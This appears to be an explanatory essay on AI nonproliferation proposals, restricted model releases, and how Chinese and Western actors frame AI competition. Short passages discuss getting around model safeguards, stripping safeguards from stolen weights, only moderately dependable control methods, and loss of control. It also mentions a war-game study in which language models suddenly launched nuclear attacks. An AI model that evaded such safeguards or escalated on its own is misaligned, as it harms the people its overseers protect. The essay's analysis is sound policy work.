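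By September 2026 the heads of AI companies were making their case to the Security Council, which had first met on the risks of AI in 2023. Amodei asked for agreements against using AI to develop biological weapons, common standards for testing models, ways to verify compliance, and international reporting of serious accidents. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, opposed a global regulator and said governments should build their own expertise and share good practices, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). Fu Cong, China's ambassador, called for stronger regulation and cross-border cooperation. A day earlier, Trump had told the General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to The Korea Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). An American veto would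 stop the Council from creating an agency like the IAEA.

In interviews the same month, Gates told NBC that AI was powerful enough to cause a billion deaths, and told Ezra Klein of the *New York Times* that it "makes nuclear weapons look like nothing". In July 2023 he had written that the risks of AI were "real but manageable".

His proposal was much milder. He wanted a law requiring developers to monitor any sophisticated model and record what people do with it, which he said would add only "a little administrative burden". He did not ask for a freeze on development. He thought a kill switch would not be enough, because the authorities need records to catch someone misusing a model that is working normally. He also expected China to want similar safeguards, since it has no more interest in bioterrorism than the United States does.

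A log of who used a nuclear warhead would not be an adequate control. Gates seems to be comparing AI with nuclear weapons only in the number of people it could kill, without wanting governments to treat every model as a bomb. He also pointed to a practical difficulty in NPR's *As AI execs worry publicly, Bill Gates would like a word* (2026). The American government developed nuclear weapons and employed many people who understood them, but private companies developed AI, and he said officials are "playing catch-up".

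### Deciding what to restrict

*Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025) sets out the fullest programme for applying nonproliferation to AI. Hendrycks and his co-authors begin with a test for any technology that has both peaceful and harmful uses. Under this test, a technology should spread freely if it helps defenders more than attackers, and governments should restrict it if it helps attackers more and could cause a catastrophe. Restriction is open to debate if the technology helps attackers but the damage would stay local.

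Proponents of these controls would restrict, among other things, AI that can engineer pathogens or attack critical infrastructure. A new virus can spread much faster than scientists can develop a vaccine. Power and water companies often run software with known flaws for years because they cannot shut down their systems for repairs or the software's maker has gone out of business. A web browser such as Chrome is easier to defend because its maker updates it often.

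But one model may be able to do all of these things. The skill used to find a flaw in a browser so that its maker can fix it can also be used to find a flaw in a waterworks. A government that applied the test to whole models would have to give up many good uses along with the bad ones, so the programme also tries to restrict particular uses.

Hendrycks and his co-authors use "rogue actors" to mean terrorist groups and small pariah states, which they consider too unpredictable to deter. They propose keeping dangerous AI from these actors by securing compute and model weights and by building safeguards into AI systems.

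### Securing compute

The first lever is to treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. Countries in the Nuclear Suppliers Group coordinate their export controls on nuclear materials, and the Australia Group does the same for ingredients of chemical and biological weapons. Hendrycks and his co-authors want similar controls on chips because compute largely determines how capable a model is. They cite a correlation of more than 95 percent between the compute used to train a model and its results on standard tests. This shows that more compute makes better models, but it doesn't show how much compute a terrorist group would need.

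Chip sellers would have to apply for a licence naming the chips, the buyer and any planned transfers. Buyers with a good record might be exempt if they reported every resale or move. Governments would hire more inspectors to visit data centres, where tamper-evident cameras like those used in nuclear verification would show that the chips were still there. Inspectors would also check that owners had scrapped the chips they declared obsolete, rather than secretly reselling them.

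Chipmakers could build some of the control into the chip. The chip could calculate its location from the time signals take to reach it from several known places. This would be accurate to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, which is usually enough to identify the country. It could then shut down if it was in a prohibited country. Other chips might need regular permission from the supplier to keep running, or connect only to approved chips, which would make it hard to assemble a large cluster from smuggled parts.

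The authors admit that these features would not be perfect. Their example of smuggling is a facility in Singapore that reroutes chips to China, which is not one of their rogue actors. Beijing would surely notice that a system that tracks every chip would help the United States in its race with China as much as it would help nonproliferation.

Hendrycks and his co-authors hope China will guard its own chips. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States helped Russia secure its uranium and chemical weapons through the Nunn–Lugar programme, because neither country wanted terrorists to get them. China might have the same reason to keep track of AI chips. But the United States is also trying to stop China from buying those chips, which makes China harder to persuade.

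### Securing model weights

Governments keep nuclear weapon designs secret and vet people before giving them access. The second lever would protect model weights and important research ideas in a similar way. Someone with a copy of the weights can remove the model's safeguards and train it for harmful work without the developer knowing.

AI companies would limit access to the weights to employees who needed it, watch for insider threats and use several layers of security in case one failed. They might even announce, truthfully or not, that the weights contained hidden backdoors, so that a thief would be afraid to use the model. Governments would change employment law to let companies check applicants' backgrounds more thoroughly. They would also require security tests and share intelligence about hackers and about dismissed employees who posed a serious risk.

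Hendrycks and his co-authors want an international ban on releasing the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist. Their precedent is the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans biological weapons.

They do not try to make the weights safe from Chinese intelligence. They think this could take years and would drive away many of the best researchers, since Chinese nationals make up at least a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies. They also think publishing a model that could help make biological weapons may be much worse than letting a rival superpower steal it, because terrorists could use a published model too.

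Aschenbrenner wanted much stricter security because he feared Chinese spies. Terrorism is another reason for stricter security, because if China can steal a dangerous model, everyone else's safety depends on how well China guards its copy.

### Safeguards within AI systems

The third lever would add safeguards to AI systems that the public can use, comparable to those for dangerous chemicals and pathogens. Some chemical plants automatically add a neutralizer if someone tries to remove a dangerous substance without permission. Companies that make DNA to order screen their customers to avoid supplying someone who wants to build a pathogen.

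Developers can train a model to refuse dangerous requests and use filters to check both what users ask and what the model answers. They can also add "circuit breakers", which interrupt the model when its internal activity suggests it is working on a weapon. Hendrycks and his co-authors report that some systems withstood tens of thousands of attempts to get past their safeguards before one succeeded.

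Companies would also check who their customers were. A virologist with a good reason to study a dangerous virus could get help that an anonymous user could not, and the company could withdraw access if she misused it. This part of the programme best preserves the benefits of AI, because it does not require withholding the whole model from everyone.

Several imperfect safeguards can work well together. If three independent layers each stop nine out of ten dangerous requests, only one request in a thousand gets through. In practice, a trick that gets past one layer may also get past the next, so the real share could be much higher. The layers also depend on the company keeping the model's weights secure. Filters and identity checks run on the company's computers, and someone who has downloaded the weights can run the model without them.

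Governments would have to test these safeguards themselves, since much of what they know about weapons of mass destruction is classified and companies cannot use it. Hendrycks and his co-authors want the law to presume a developer partly responsible if someone uses its AI to cause great harm. They do not want governments to license AI models as they license nuclear plants, because they think safety practices change too fast and most agencies know too little. Presuming responsibility should encourage companies to improve their safeguards, but no company could pay for the damage of a pandemic, so in the worst cases the threat of a lawsuit may deter companies little more than the threat of bankruptcy already does.

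This lever also covers loss of control. The precedent is biosafety levels, which require laboratories to take stricter precautions with more dangerous pathogens. Developers would isolate their most capable systems from outside networks, monitor them constantly and limit the information those systems have about their surroundings. The authors call current methods of controlling models "only moderately dependable". They think a developer that handed AI research over to AI systems at full speed would probably lose control even with the best existing safeguards. To address that danger, they rely much more on deterring such a project than on making it safe.

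### Restricted release in practice

AI companies have already begun to withhold their most dangerous capabilities. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the general public because the model could launch cyberattacks. Anthropic gave access to selected companies and to organisations that maintain widely used software, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers found them.

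The Los Angeles Times reported that people feared the model could break into government databases, banks and healthcare systems. The alarm spread to Beijing, and before Trump's state visit to China, officials from both countries discussed reviving talks on an emergency channel for AI. Sullivan said the Trump administration had previously shown little interest in such talks.

OpenAI took a different approach with GPT-6 Astra, releasing a public version that refuses advanced cyber requests. On 1 September 2026, two days before the release began, OpenAI named Astra its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in its framework for judging dangerous capabilities. The framework's 2025 version applies this level to a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Only a small group of testers would get Astra's full cyber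 capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. OpenAI planned to give more organisations access later, with looser restrictions.

Anthropic withheld its whole model from the public, while OpenAI released its model but withheld some of its capabilities. OpenAI's approach lets a teacher or an accountant benefit from the new model, but it works only if hackers cannot get around the model's refusals. Anthropic's approach relies less on the model's own safeguards, but it also prevents the public from using the model for harmless work. Both companies kept the weights, so they could still cut off a customer.

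Giving defenders a head start makes sense, but it helps some much more than others. A browser maker can fix a flaw and send the update to its users within days, while a small water utility with twenty-year-old software may still be vulnerable when a comparable model becomes available to everyone.

These restrictions resemble nonproliferation, but the companies adopted them voluntarily and can drop them. A competitor can also release a similar model at any time. In December 2026 Gates asked the incoming Congress to make such restrictions mandatory. His open letter, as described in *Bill Gates wants new Congress to make AI a top priority* (Fried, 2026), calls for a ban on releasing sufficiently powerful models in forms that let people remove the safeguards. Such a ban would rule out open-weight releases of those models. Under his proposal, companies would also have to share their safety evaluations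 with the government before releasing their most advanced models, and federal regulators could enforce the restrictions.

An American law could not stop a Chinese company from publishing an equally dangerous model. Gates therefore also wants the United States to work with China on cyber and biological risks, and to make progress before Trump hosts the G7 summit in 2027.

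## How Chinese officials, officers and scholars describe AI competition

The cooperation Gates hopes for depends partly on how people in Beijing see AI competition. Americans often judge this from a few translated phrases, without asking who wrote them or for whom. Party and government planners tell officials and companies what to work on. People's Liberation Army (PLA) officers write for other officers about how to fight. Diplomats speak to foreign governments, many from poorer countries whose votes China wants at the UN. Scholars and company heads can speculate more freely but cannot openly attack Party policy.

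### Party and state plans

The State Council's 2017 plan, which Schmidt repeated as a warning, contains a good deal of race language. In DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the plan calls AI "a new focus of international competition", urges China to build a "first-mover advantage", and says the main developed countries are already trying to seize the initiative. The planners thought they were responding to a race that others had started, much as American officials did when they read the plan.

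The State Council's 2017 "New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan" openly lists China's weaknesses, including a lack of original theory and high-end chips. It calls for China to match the world's best by 2020, lead in some technologies by 2025 and become the "world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030. It also sets an industrial target for each date, including a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan (about $150 billion) by 2030. China could meet all these targets without building AGI or excluding other countries from the field.

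The planners wanted AI for national defence and called for civilian and military researchers to share their results. They also wanted it to keep order at home, partly by helping the authorities "grasp group cognition and psychological changes in a timely manner". Foreign readers looking for a military threat can easily miss this domestic aim, but Chinese leaders consider the survival of their own rule part of security.

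In August 2025 the State Council (2025) launched the AI+ Initiative, telling ministries and provinces to spread AI through science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. It set adoption targets for AI agents and a new generation of smart devices of more than 70 percent by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. The initiative doesn't mention AGI. A provincial official who wanted to please Beijing would do better to put AI into local factories and hospitals than to fund a superintelligence laboratory.

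The initiative also calls for AI that is "safe, reliable, and controllable", a phrase that may have less to do with Western worries about runaway AI than it seems. In a note to the State Council text, CSET's translator explains that the Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety from accidents and security from enemies. In Chinese industrial policy, "controllable" often describes technology that foreigners cannot cut off.

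China's 15th Five-Year Plan came out in March 2026. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments, Paul Triolo of the Asia Society says it puts more emphasis on security than the previous plan, which officials drafted before the American chip controls. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute counted 52 mentions of AI, up from six in the 2021 plan. He sees striking similarities to Trump's AI Action Plan, since both governments treat AI as crucial to strategic competition. He also points to Chinese military metaphors such as "storm heavily fortified positions".

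The metaphors are weaker evidence than they seem, because the Party used much the same language for its campaign against rural poverty. Chorzempa also quotes a line about "fierce international competition", but in EUCLERA's English translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, the line appears in an opening survey of China's overall situation and applies to the economy in general. Chinese leaders clearly expect a hostile world, but they may expect as much hostility in trade in soybeans and machine tools as in AI.

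Chinese officials do want to lead in AI. *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026), from MIT FutureTech, reports that the plan promises "extraordinary measures" to make China a world leader in AI and other advanced technologies. It quotes the researcher Meicen Sun as saying that five years earlier Chinese science officials were still worried about falling too far behind the United States. But the German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* finds that Beijing treats AI as a general-purpose technology and prioritizes its wide use over an exclusive focus on the most advanced models. On that reading, China would be leading if its factories, hospitals and offices used AI better than those of any other country, even if the best model was American.

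### One Chinese term for two ideas

The 15th Five-Year Plan mentions AGI in part of one sentence, which encourages "actively exploring pathways towards general AI", in EUCLERA's translation. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. A post on the online forum LessWrong makes a stronger claim in its title, *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, but its readers disputed the translation.

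The Chinese term *tongyong rengong zhineng* combines *tongyong*, meaning general or for general use, with *rengong zhineng*, meaning artificial intelligence. Chinese speakers commonly use it for both "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) and "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which English speakers can distinguish. GovAI's *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing* lists "general artificial intelligence" as another translation. The choice of translation matters because general-purpose AI already exists, for example in chatbots that can translate a letter, write code and explain a tax form, and a government can want more of it without wanting AGI.

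William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang of CSET think the dispute is a distraction. In an interview with Mercy Kuo, *Chinese artificial general intelligence myths and misinformation*, they explain that the researcher Pei Wang proposed the Chinese term for the idea his colleague Ben Goertzel popularized as AGI. Their team has studied thousands of Chinese documents on AI and found that writers use the two terms interchangeably, often adding "AGI" in brackets. They conclude that both countries are talking about "the same endgame".

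This is good evidence about researchers, but officials may not use a term as its inventor did. A note in CSET's translation of a Chinese essay on American AI narratives explains that the translators rendered the same characters as "general purpose AI". In the Five-Year Plan, the next sentence is about general-purpose language models and models for particular industries, which favours the modest reading. But nobody needs to explore pathways towards something that companies already sell, so the planners probably had something more ambitious in mind, though they gave it no date or budget.

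Official interest has also come and gone. The 2017 plan used the term once, in a list of research topics. The Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, discussed AGI in April 2023, according to Sinolytics' *Chasing artificial general intelligence* (2025), which adds that China had not made it an official national goal. Xi did not mention it at a Politburo study session on AI in 2025. Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* nevertheless finds a clear line of policy from 2017 to the AI+ Initiative. That is right only if the ambiguous term means AGI nearly every time it appears and the initiative is about AGI without naming it.

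### Intelligentized warfare

Chinese military theorists describe modern war as passing through mechanized, informatized and intelligentized stages. To attack a warship, a mechanized navy relies on faster ships and bigger guns, while an informatized one uses satellites and networks to send the target's position to a missile crew hundreds of kilometres away. In intelligentized warfare, software would find the ship in large numbers of images, propose which weapons to use and direct a swarm of drones that change course together as the ship defends itself. Commanders might approve each step or only set the aim. The side that decides faster would have the advantage, which tempts both sides to leave more decisions to machines.

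China's 2019 defence white paper described intelligent warfare as "on the horizon" and warned of technological surprise and a widening gap between the PLA and the leading armed forces. The PLA is still working on mechanization, informatization and intelligentization at the same time. The 15th Five-Year Plan calls on it to "fast-track the development of unmanned, intelligent combat forces and counter-capabilities", and the defence publisher Janes describes the move to intelligentized warfare as one of the plan's military priorities.

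Much of the Chinese fear of falling behind in AI comes from watching the United States. In *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), Elsa Kania found that American military projects had influenced the PLA's early thinking about AI. Chinese generals competing for money also have good reason to stress how far ahead the Americans are, as American generals do with China.

*Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (Rong and Hu, 2025), which filled a page of the army's newspaper, *PLA Daily*, covers much more than drones and targeting. Both men belong to the National Defense University, which trains China's most senior commanders. Hu, who held the rank of major general, designed the PLA's first large-scale computer war-gaming system. They mostly write "AGI" in English letters, which leaves little doubt that they mean artificial general intelligence.

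Rong and Hu expect AGI to speed up science, and so to do much more than improve existing weapons. They also think it would favour the attacker. If attack is easier than defence, each side is safer striking first, so each has more reason to fear the other and war becomes more likely. Jervis described the same danger in his work on the security dilemma.

Rong and Hu compare AGI with nuclear, biological and chemical technologies and consider it easier to use and more likely to spread. They fear that armies will use immature AGI weapons in battle and that cheap systems will set off a new arms race. People who frame AI as a weapon of mass destruction would agree about the danger. But if the technology spreads as easily as Rong and Hu think, nonproliferation will be much harder than it was for nuclear weapons.

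Rong and Hu question whether an army could control AGI. They cite the AI scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who said he had never seen something less intelligent control something more intelligent, and a war-gaming study in which language models suddenly launched nuclear attacks. They also see a problem for deterrence, because an army that won't let AGI fire weapons gives up much of its power to frighten an enemy, but letting it do so means trusting a machine with human lives. Rong and Hu advise officers to study AGI "so as not to fall behind" and to prepare for an enemy's surprise attack with it.

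Editors at *PLA Daily* check that articles fit the Party line, so this one was at least acceptable, though not necessarily doctrine. The article's English translator, who worked with AI assistance, saw no follow-up to its argument about AGI. PLA writers turned instead to practical matters such as procurement and uses for the Chinese model DeepSeek.

### The diplomats' version

Chinese diplomats reject the arms race frame as "zero-sum" or "Cold War" thinking. In a 2021 position paper on military AI, China asked all states, especially the major powers, not to seek absolute military advantage. In July 2023 Zhang Jun, then China's UN ambassador, told the Security Council that AI must not become a "runaway wild horse" and that people must always be able to press the stop button. Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative, announced that October, opposed exclusive groups that obstruct other countries'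 AI development.

The Chinese government published its Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, three days after Trump's AI Action Plan. Trump's officials had promised American dominance. The Chinese plan offered developing countries help with infrastructure and training, supported open-source AI, and proposed governing AI mainly through the UN. Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could otherwise become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. A month later, the AI+ Initiative called AI an "international public good", and the 15th Five-Year Plan supports a new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization.

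Much of this serves China's own interests. China gains customers and influence if poorer countries build on its models, and Beijing loses nothing by opposing groups that exclude it. Its record on military AI also falls short of its language. In 2018 China backed a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but defined them so narrowly that the ban would have covered hardly any weapon an army might want. In 2024 it declined to endorse principles for military AI that about 60 countries accepted in Seoul.

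Chinese state media have also published criticism of the word "race". Edemilson Paraná, an outside contributor to the official weekly *Beijing Review*, argues in *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026) that the word hides how much AI depends on researchers, companies and supply chains in many countries. He accepts that the rivalry is real and will continue. He also reports that when Xi and Trump met in September 2026, they said their countries should "leverage respective strengths rather than guard against each other", though American and Chinese planners seem unlikely to follow that advice on chips.

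### Nonproliferation as a pretext

Chinese officials agree that some people should not have dangerous AI. Xi's 2023 initiative called for joint efforts to keep terrorists and organized criminals from misusing it. In September 2025 a Chinese standards committee published a new version of its AI safety framework, which warns that AI could help extremist groups obtain knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. Hendrycks and Gates make the same uplift argument.

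Beijing objects to being treated as a suspect under export controls. China belongs to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, but not to the Australia Group or to the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which mostly Western governments coordinate export controls on technology with military uses. To outsiders, these groups can look like clubs of rich countries deciding what everyone else may buy. When Washington cites the danger of weapons to justify restricting chips, Chinese officials see an old method of holding back a competitor.

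China took this complaint to the UN General Assembly in 2021 with a resolution on the peaceful uses of technology. The resolution supported nonproliferation but expressed concern about undue restrictions on exports to developing countries for peaceful purposes. It passed with fewer than half of the UN's members in favour. The United States and most of its allies voted against it because they feared it would weaken export controls that prevent the spread of weapons. In 2024 China sponsored a resolution on helping developing countries build their AI capabilities, and the Assembly adopted it without a vote.

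The State Council's November 2025 white paper on arms control discusses nonproliferation and the peaceful use of technology together. It objects to countries stretching the idea of national security to justify restrictions, and lists AI, outer space and cyberspace among the new fields that need international rules.

The complaint has some merit, because the United States has openly justified its chip rules by the need to stay ahead, which goes beyond nonproliferation. But a restriction can serve both purposes, as China's own practice shows. When its Commerce Ministry began requiring licences for exports of several rare earths in April 2025, days after Trump announced new tariffs, it gave nonproliferation as one of its reasons.

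### Securitization inside China

In *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China* (2021), the political scientist Jinghan Zeng uses securitization theory to argue that the central government deliberately presents AI as a security matter to mobilize local governments, companies, scholars and the public. The government can draw on an old fear of falling behind in technology. Chinese schoolchildren learn that this is why foreign powers defeated and humiliated the country in the 19th century, and a popular saying holds that the backward get beaten. Chinese leaders also fear for the security of their own rule, and AI offers them better surveillance.

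Zeng's emphasis on mobilization makes sense because the Chinese government needs provinces to spend money and companies to follow its priorities, though it hardly needs public permission for exceptional measures. It is harder to tell whether the audience is convinced, since a mayor who announces an AI industrial park may believe that the nation is in danger or may want a subsidy and a promotion.

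Zeng also thinks securitization could hurt China's ambitions by encouraging inward-looking technological nationalism. Chinese AI has relied on foreign research, foreign-trained scientists and open exchange, and officials who see these as threats will make it harder for China to benefit from them. Since he wrote, American chip controls have made self-reliance look wiser. A Chinese official who warned in 2021 that foreigners might cut off China's access to technology could say in 2026 that he was right.

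### Scholars and company heads

Chinese experts disagree about AGI at least as much as Americans do. Zhu Songchun, a computer scientist who heads an institute for general AI in Beijing, proposed in March 2023 that the government treat AGI like "two bombs, one satellite", the programme that gave China nuclear weapons, missiles and its first satellite. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a Manhattan Project for AGI more than a year later. But Zhu doubts that large language models lead to AGI, so his programme would be quite different from Aschenbrenner's trillion-dollar build-out.

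Other leading scientists worry more about safety. Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, who won the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, joined Western researchers in Beijing in 2024 to propose red lines for AI. One was that no AI system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025, *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*). Yan Xuetong, a specialist in international relations, expects digital technology to be at the centre of China's rivalry with the United States. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, has argued for working with Americans to reduce the risks of AI.

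Some writers in China distrust talk of an AI race. The Chinese essay in the CSET translation argues that American stories about AI create a "confidence gap" that makes companies elsewhere lose heart and invest cautiously, while international capital flows to the United States and funds more research there. Gilad Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, writes in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) that officials and companies, particularly in the United States and China, use the race as an argument against regulating AI.

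The heads of Chinese AI companies talk about AGI much more freely than officials do. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has said "Our destination is AGI", and Zhang Peng of Zhipu has said his company exists to explore what AGI is, according to the introduction to the translation of Rong and Hu's article. Alibaba's chief executive has called AGI the company's primary objective. Their American competitors say much the same, and such statements help attract investors and talented engineers in either country. The statements are good evidence of what the founders want, but they don't commit the Chinese state to funding it.

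### What official silence about AGI can tell us

Geopolitechs' *What is AGI* contrasts the intense American debate about AGI with the caution of official Chinese statements. That caution could reflect doubt, indifference or secrecy, and it is hard to tell which from policy documents. China's leaders may want AGI without saying so publicly.

In DigiChina's forum, the writer Johanna Costigan observes that Chinese officials give companies their cues through policies and slogans, and that they have sent very few about AGI. This is fairly good evidence against a national mobilization, because a government that wanted the whole country to work towards AGI would have to tell banks, provincial governments and state-owned companies to do so.

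The lack of public signs of a Chinese AGI programme is much weaker evidence against a small secret programme than against a large one. The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh found little sign of a top-down Chinese effort to build AGI, but he acknowledged that he could not see into the defence sector. China did not publicise its work on the atomic bomb before its first test in 1964. A secret AGI programme large enough to compete with the American companies would still need enormous numbers of chips and a lot of electricity, which are harder to hide than a policy.

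## The critics' case against the race story and the interests they see behind it

Many Western scholars reject the race story. Some doubt that China has an AGI programme, and some say AI is too broad a technology for any country to win a race for it. Others say the story is popular in Washington because it is useful to AI companies, defence contractors and the agencies that buy from them. Still others accept that the two countries are rivals but fear that racing would make AI more dangerous. The critics include people with long experience of war and diplomacy. Contributors to the Bennett School's *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), a collection of essays from Cambridge, include Lawrence Freedman, a historian of nuclear strategy, and Taro Kono, a former Japanese foreign minister.

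### Whether a country can win at AI

In *Artificial Intelligence Isn't an Arms Race*, Pascal and Hwang (2019) compared machine learning to a toolbox. One tool recognized objects in pictures and another composed symphonies, and it was unclear what it would mean for a country to win at all of them. They still thought American leadership in AI was imperative, and wanted the United States to outpace its rivals in military and intelligence uses. But they objected to letting those uses dominate the country's whole approach to AI, because that would make it harder to talk to China about AI in nuclear command or to share data and software for problems such as pandemics.

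Their argument was stronger in 2019, when different tasks usually needed different systems. One model can write code, interpret images and find flaws in software, so it now makes more sense to say that one country has better AI than another. Pascal and Hwang also expected AI to improve military equipment only incrementally for the foreseeable future. That prediction now looks wrong for cyber operations. But a country with the best model still gains little in medicine or farming until its hospitals and farmers use it.

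Justin Sherman made a similar case in a 2019 report for the think tank New America, and added that American and Chinese researchers and companies depended on one another. Export controls have since cut many of those ties. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies military technology, argued in 2021 that armed forces were spending too little on AI to call it an arms race. Budget figures in Transformer's history of the race story support him. The Pentagon's request for AI grew from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, but the 2024 figure was only about 0.2 percent of its total request. Scharre still feared that armed forces would skip tests to field AI before their rivals did, which can happen at any level of spending.

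Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in *The AI Race Isn’t Real* that a race needs a finish line and that AI has none. In the space race, which Trump's AI Action Plan brings to mind, the finish line was landing on the Moon. They think an American lead is worth having, but want the government to weigh its benefits against its costs, as it does for medicines and cars. Their objection is much stronger against the White House's talk of markets and standards than against Aschenbrenner, who treats superintelligence as the finish line.

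### Who uses the language of competition

*Mainframes*, CSET's study of news articles from 2012 to 2019, covers Reuters, *Foreign Affairs* and the military website *Defense One*. CSET counted any description of AI as a contest between governments or companies, including an "arms race", a "Sputnik moment" or a "battle for talent". The number of articles with such descriptions grew over the period, although their share of all AI articles peaked in 2015. Over time, more of them also urged a change or criticized the language itself.

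The choice of outlets probably affected the results. A website about the military will quote a lot of Pentagon officials, and CSET found that *Defense One* carried more attempts to urge a change than Reuters did. Outside the United States, the French and Russian governments were the institutions most often connected with such attempts, so American lobbyists can't be the only source of this language. In a follow-up study of more than seven million articles from 2012 to 2020, CSET found that competition was a more common way of describing AI than killer robots, an economic gold rush or a world without work. Neither study can show whether the speakers believed what they said, or whether their words changed any policy.

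### The race as an argument against regulation

The best evidence that companies use the race for their own ends comes from fights over particular laws. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg testified to the Senate after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. He warned that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would make America fall behind its Chinese competitors, according to Transformer. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, found that opponents also cited the race to argue against a federal privacy law, a set of antitrust bills in 2022 and a bill on AI accountability.

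California's SB 1047 would have required AI companies to test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that told Californians the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, but the China argument may have had little to do with his decision. His main stated objection was that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of how people used them. Not everyone who believed in the race opposed the bill. Anthropic, whose chief executive wants democracies to stay ahead of China, told Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

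In March 2025 OpenAI sent the White House its suggestions for the AI Action Plan. The document named China more than 30 times and invoked it in every policy proposal, by Transformer's count. OpenAI wanted faster construction of data centres, more use of AI in government and looser copyright restrictions on training data. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) cites the copyright request as an example of a company using the race to oppose a specific rule. The race is a better argument for some of these requests than for others. A data centre that opens a year late can delay a new model. Paying authors mostly costs money, though a company that could not get permission to use some works would have less data than a Chinese rival that ignored copyright.

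Two months later the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Arbel and Tokson quote a technology lobbyist who said the country was in a race with China and that a "fractured, state-by-state system will only slow us down". The American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Meta funds, ran advertisements about the race on Facebook and television that year. Its chief executive warned that a patchwork of state laws would help China surge ahead.

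Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at New America, told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". This seems exaggerated, since the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban on state AI laws from the budget bill.

AI companies and their investors have also put money into elections. In August 2025, Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman of OpenAI launched Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that may spend unlimited sums on campaigns if it does not coordinate with the candidates). It raised more than $100 million to support candidates who favour the AI industry and to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Meta set up two super PACs, one to influence AI policy in California and one to support candidates for state office.

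Abiri calls the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race "Regulation Sacrifice". He argues that it makes sense only if going faster brings a lasting lead, rules slow companies down a lot, and the extra speed does more for national security than the rules would. He rejects all three assumptions. But much of the research he cites on whether rules slow innovation is about environmental regulation, and a limit on exhaust fumes has little in common with a safety test that delays a model's release. He thinks the belief survives because companies want freedom from oversight, politicians want simple stories, and the public is ready to see competition everywhere.

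### What a motive can prove

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh goes further than most critics, calling the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence and lasting dominance "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" in a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote. Amadori and colleagues report that he thinks the actual race to AGI is mostly between American companies. *When the Chips Are Down* (2026), which he wrote with Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, examines the technology industry's part in spreading the story. Transformer based much of its history on that paper.

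Critics point to the financial interests of some of the people and companies that promoted the race story. In 2017, according to a *New Yorker* report that Transformer cites, Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and asked for billions of dollars of public money so that OpenAI could compete. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". The software company Palantir and Scale AI called for a bigger Pentagon AI budget to counter China, and during the same period Palantir won military contracts worth up to $10 billion and Scale won one worth $249 million. Shortly after publishing *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund that invested mainly in energy, chips and data centres.

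But a claim can be true even when people profit from it. British aircraft makers profited from warnings about the German air force in the 1930s, and Germany really was rearming. We would also expect Aschenbrenner to start his fund if he believed his own essay.

Biden's senior officials, who had no AI products to sell, also believed in the race. They told reporters privately that keeping China from winning governed every decision they made about AI. Critics answer that these officials got the idea from people close to the industry. Schmidt had chaired the National Security Commission on AI, whose members included many industry insiders. Open Philanthropy, a foundation with close links to Anthropic, funded CSET, RAND and a fellowship that placed AI specialists in Congress and federal agencies.

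These links help explain how the idea spread, but they don't make the officials a front for AI companies. Open Philanthropy wanted to prevent global catastrophes. Paul Triolo's account in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* also begins with danger, describing how a general worry in 2021 and 2022 about the misuse of advanced AI turned into a worry about China in particular. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is also Transformer's main funder, as Transformer discloses. Funding alone isn't enough to discredit an argument, and rejecting work on that basis would exclude some of the best research on both sides.

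The companies also disagree about what the race requires. Anthropic cites the race to argue for chip controls, which hold back its Chinese competitors, while Nvidia cites it to argue against them because it wants to sell the chips. The AI Now Institute calls the race a "double-edged sword" for companies such as Nvidia and Oracle because the controls close off a huge market. This disagreement makes it hard to believe that the industry as a whole invented the race for its own benefit. The critics can reply that a story is especially useful to lobbyists if it can justify opposite policies.

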